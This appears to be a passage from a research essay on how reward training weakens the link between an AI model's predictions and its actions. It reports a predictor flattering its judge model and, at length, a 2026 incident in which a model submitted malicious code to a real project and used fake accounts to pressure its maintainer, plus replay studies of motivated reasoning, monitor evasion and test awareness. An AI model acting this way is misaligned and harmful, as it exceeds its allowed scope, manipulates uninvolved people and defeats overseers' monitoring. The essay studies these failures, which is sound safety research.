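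The reward still has to measure accuracy well. The predictor in *Qwen-AgentWorld* learned to raise its score by flattering the model that judged it, even though it was not rewarded for acting. Flattery would not help under Bengio and colleagues' ideal objective, which only the correct probabilities minimise. Real training can only approximate that objective, and a capable network might exploit the errors in the approximation.

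The harder case is a predictor that can become competitive only by running commands, searching for information and learning from the results. Bengio and colleagues would let the surrounding program use tools like these to answer a question more accurately. They would judge any learned component that chose the tools by how much it improved the predictions. They accept that their safety argument would not cover training the Predictor itself on the consequences of its actions. They argue only informally that a predictor can compete without such training.

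If it can't, Scientist AI may not be able to check the most capable agents, because a guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it guards. It could still answer narrower questions where the evidence is easy to get. For example, a Predictor that had never managed a server could compare a database before and after a trial clean-up and report which customer records were missing.

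## Evidence from released models

Most of the experiments so far used models that researchers had trained themselves and could compare before and after reinforcement learning. Released models are more capable, but outsiders rarely see the earlier version. They can check whether a released model's claims match the facts and whether its actions match its claims, but they usually can't tell whether reward caused a mismatch.

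### Calibration and hallucination

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) contains one of the few direct comparisons of a model before and after post-training. On part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the calibration error of the model's answer probabilities rose from 0.007 to 0.074. The model still seemed to have as much knowledge as before, since its average score on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams was 73.7% before post-training and 74.0% after. An increase in error of about seven percentage points could matter a great deal for a rule that forbids the clean-up command above a 5% risk, even if the agent had lost no knowledge.

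The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward, because GPT-4's post-training also included supervised fine-tuning. It covers the probabilities of answer letters, not forecasts the model writes in words.

OpenAI's 2025 system card for the reasoning model o3 compares it with an earlier model, o1, on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. o3 hallucinated at a rate of 33% and o1 at 16%, although o3 also gave more correct answers (59% against 47%). OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong. If the two rates are shares of the same questions, o3 answered 92% of them and o1 answered 63%. On that assumption, 36% of o3's answers were wrong, compared with 25% of o1's, so o3 was also less reliable when it answered. Some of this difference would be expected if the additional questions o3 answered were harder.

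Wei, Yang and colleagues deliberately produced a similar pattern using a reward that treated "I don't know" as a wrong answer. That makes reward a plausible cause for o3 too, but other changes OpenAI made between o1 and o3 could also explain the pattern.

Comparisons between finished models can also miss large differences in conduct. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. A month later, Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test.

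### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against cyberattacks. In nine of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

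During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a "persona" who was part of the exercise. If it had simply been mistaken about that, the incident would be a failure of prediction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replaying the episode in a simulation.

Their method relies on the summaries that long-running agents write of their own work when the history gets too long. They took the summary from just before the model submitted its code and reworded the parts that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the model was on the real internet. Starting from each version of the summary, they either let the model continue its task with simulated replies to its tool calls or asked it directly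 about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Its attack rate didn't change. Even with all 16 additions, it continued in every one of 25 samples, where continuing includes preparing an attack as well as attempting one. (A run of 25 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 89%.)

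However, when the summary also contained a section telling the model not to attack, the model continued in only 3 of 25 samples. Järviniemi and colleagues find those three concerning, though they note that such limits would normally appear in the system or user prompt. The other 22 samples are just as informative about insulation of use. The model evidently took in the summary and could act on it, but it changed its action after a prohibition and not after facts about the victim. A clean-up agent like this would stop if told not to run the command but carry on if told that the folder holds customer records. The rule about customer data would be useless with such an agent, because to apply it the agent would have to work out for itself that the records make the command forbidden.

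### Arguments for one conclusion

Järviniemi and colleagues also studied how the models justified their actions. They listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid and counted them in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the project's instruction file for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the target was planted, though many human programmers use such files. In 34%, it argued that the designers must control the maintainer because the exercise had to be solvable. It thereby assumed that the attack was the intended solution.

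Every invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 also gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

The count is weaker evidence than it looks. The maintainer was real, so a bad argument for that conclusion would have been harder to spot. A model that answers "real" also has little reason to argue that the maintainer is simulated, so Mythos 5's high count partly reflects the fact that it gave the wrong answer more often.

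One result from the replays is harder to dismiss. In the runs with all 16 additions, the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about the maintainer after every turn. The further it got with the task, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence didn't support this. Its weights were fixed, so the change came from the text of the episode, much of which the model had written. In a few answers, it cited its own attack plan as a reason to think the exercise's designers controlled the account. This resembles the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues describe.

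Such reasoning also makes agents harder to monitor. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Those models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they had more reason to make the mistake than Mythos 5 had in the replays. Järviniemi and colleagues recount that in one of those cases, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. The clean-up agent could mislead a monitor in the same way by writing that the server is only a test copy. Models do write such things during real work. OpenAI found statements about being in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

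### Other models and awareness of the test

To see how common the behaviour was, the researchers built 100 simulated security exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. When a model didn't try, they classified the main reason stated in its reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
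| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same attack rate, but only Opus 5.5's stated reasons for not attacking were mainly the harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5 might attack if attacking were easier. A developer who saw only the attack rate couldn't tell whether a model held back because it predicted harm.

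Opus 4.8 ran out of room for text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its attack rate might have been higher with more room. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently with real results.

Anthropic's later models attacked far less than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the drop came from training or from awareness of being tested. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that the exercise might be a test of its alignment, while the newer models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to attribute the drop to either cause.

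The newest models make this question harder to settle. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, based on readings of the model's internal activity during audits. The readings connected awareness of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema objects, the card gives little indication of which way the awareness pushed the choices, or how far.

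### What the gap between answer and action could mean

One explanation is that Mythos 5 represented the maintainer as a real person while it attacked, but this representation didn't influence its choice. That would be a failure of insulation of use, like the rerouted information in the small worlds. Another is that the model could work out the truth when asked but didn't do so during the task. A third is that its answers never expressed a belief, and it had only learned what a responsible reply to such a question sounds like.

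The third explanation fits Mythos 5 poorly. A learned reply would probably have been the same whatever the summary contained, but the model's answers changed as the evidence accumulated. The explanation remains possible for several other models. When asked whether an attack would harm a real person, they said yes almost regardless of the summary, and six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Mythos 5, often attacked anyway. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 of these still showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Because the answers depend this much on the question's wording, they are a poor measure of what a model expects.

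Of the first two explanations, the transcripts better support the one in which the models had the relevant knowledge but the task never prompted them to use it. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any reasoning about real-world harm, and that reasoning often came with a statement that the target was simulated. But a model can represent something without writing it down. The drift in Mythos 5's answers complicates both explanations, because the model may no longer have represented the maintainer as real by the time it acted.

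Testing the model's activations could distinguish the three. Researchers would fit a probe for "this target is a real, uninvolved person" on data that includes cases where the model's answer is false. They would read the probe just before the attack and again while the model answers the question, then strengthen the representation and check whether the model still attacks.

| Explanation | Represented just before the attack | Represented while answering | Effect of strengthening it |
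|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge present but unused | Yes | Yes | Attack continues |
| Knowledge not called up during the task | No | Yes | Attack probably stops |
| Answer never reflected a belief | No | No | Uncertain |

Outsiders can't run this on a model whose weights are secret, but they could ask the question immediately before the attack and leave the model's answer in its history. If Mythos 5 then stopped, the knowledge had probably been available but not retrieved. A control would need to insert an unrelated question of the same length, because any interruption might lead the model to treat the situation as a test.

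Neither test would show whether reward produced the gap. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, as it did in Howe and Carroll's experiments. They call their evidence indirect because they had no information about how Anthropic trained the model. Anthropic could test this by giving the same edited summaries to versions of Mythos 5 saved before and during reinforcement learning. An early version might be unable to carry out the whole attack, but comparing the versions would require only each one's next action and its answer to the question, because the summary already describes the earlier work. If the early version declined to continue and later ones attacked while giving the same answer, training had weakened the link between the prediction and the choice. If the early version also attacked, the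 link was missing before reinforcement learning began.
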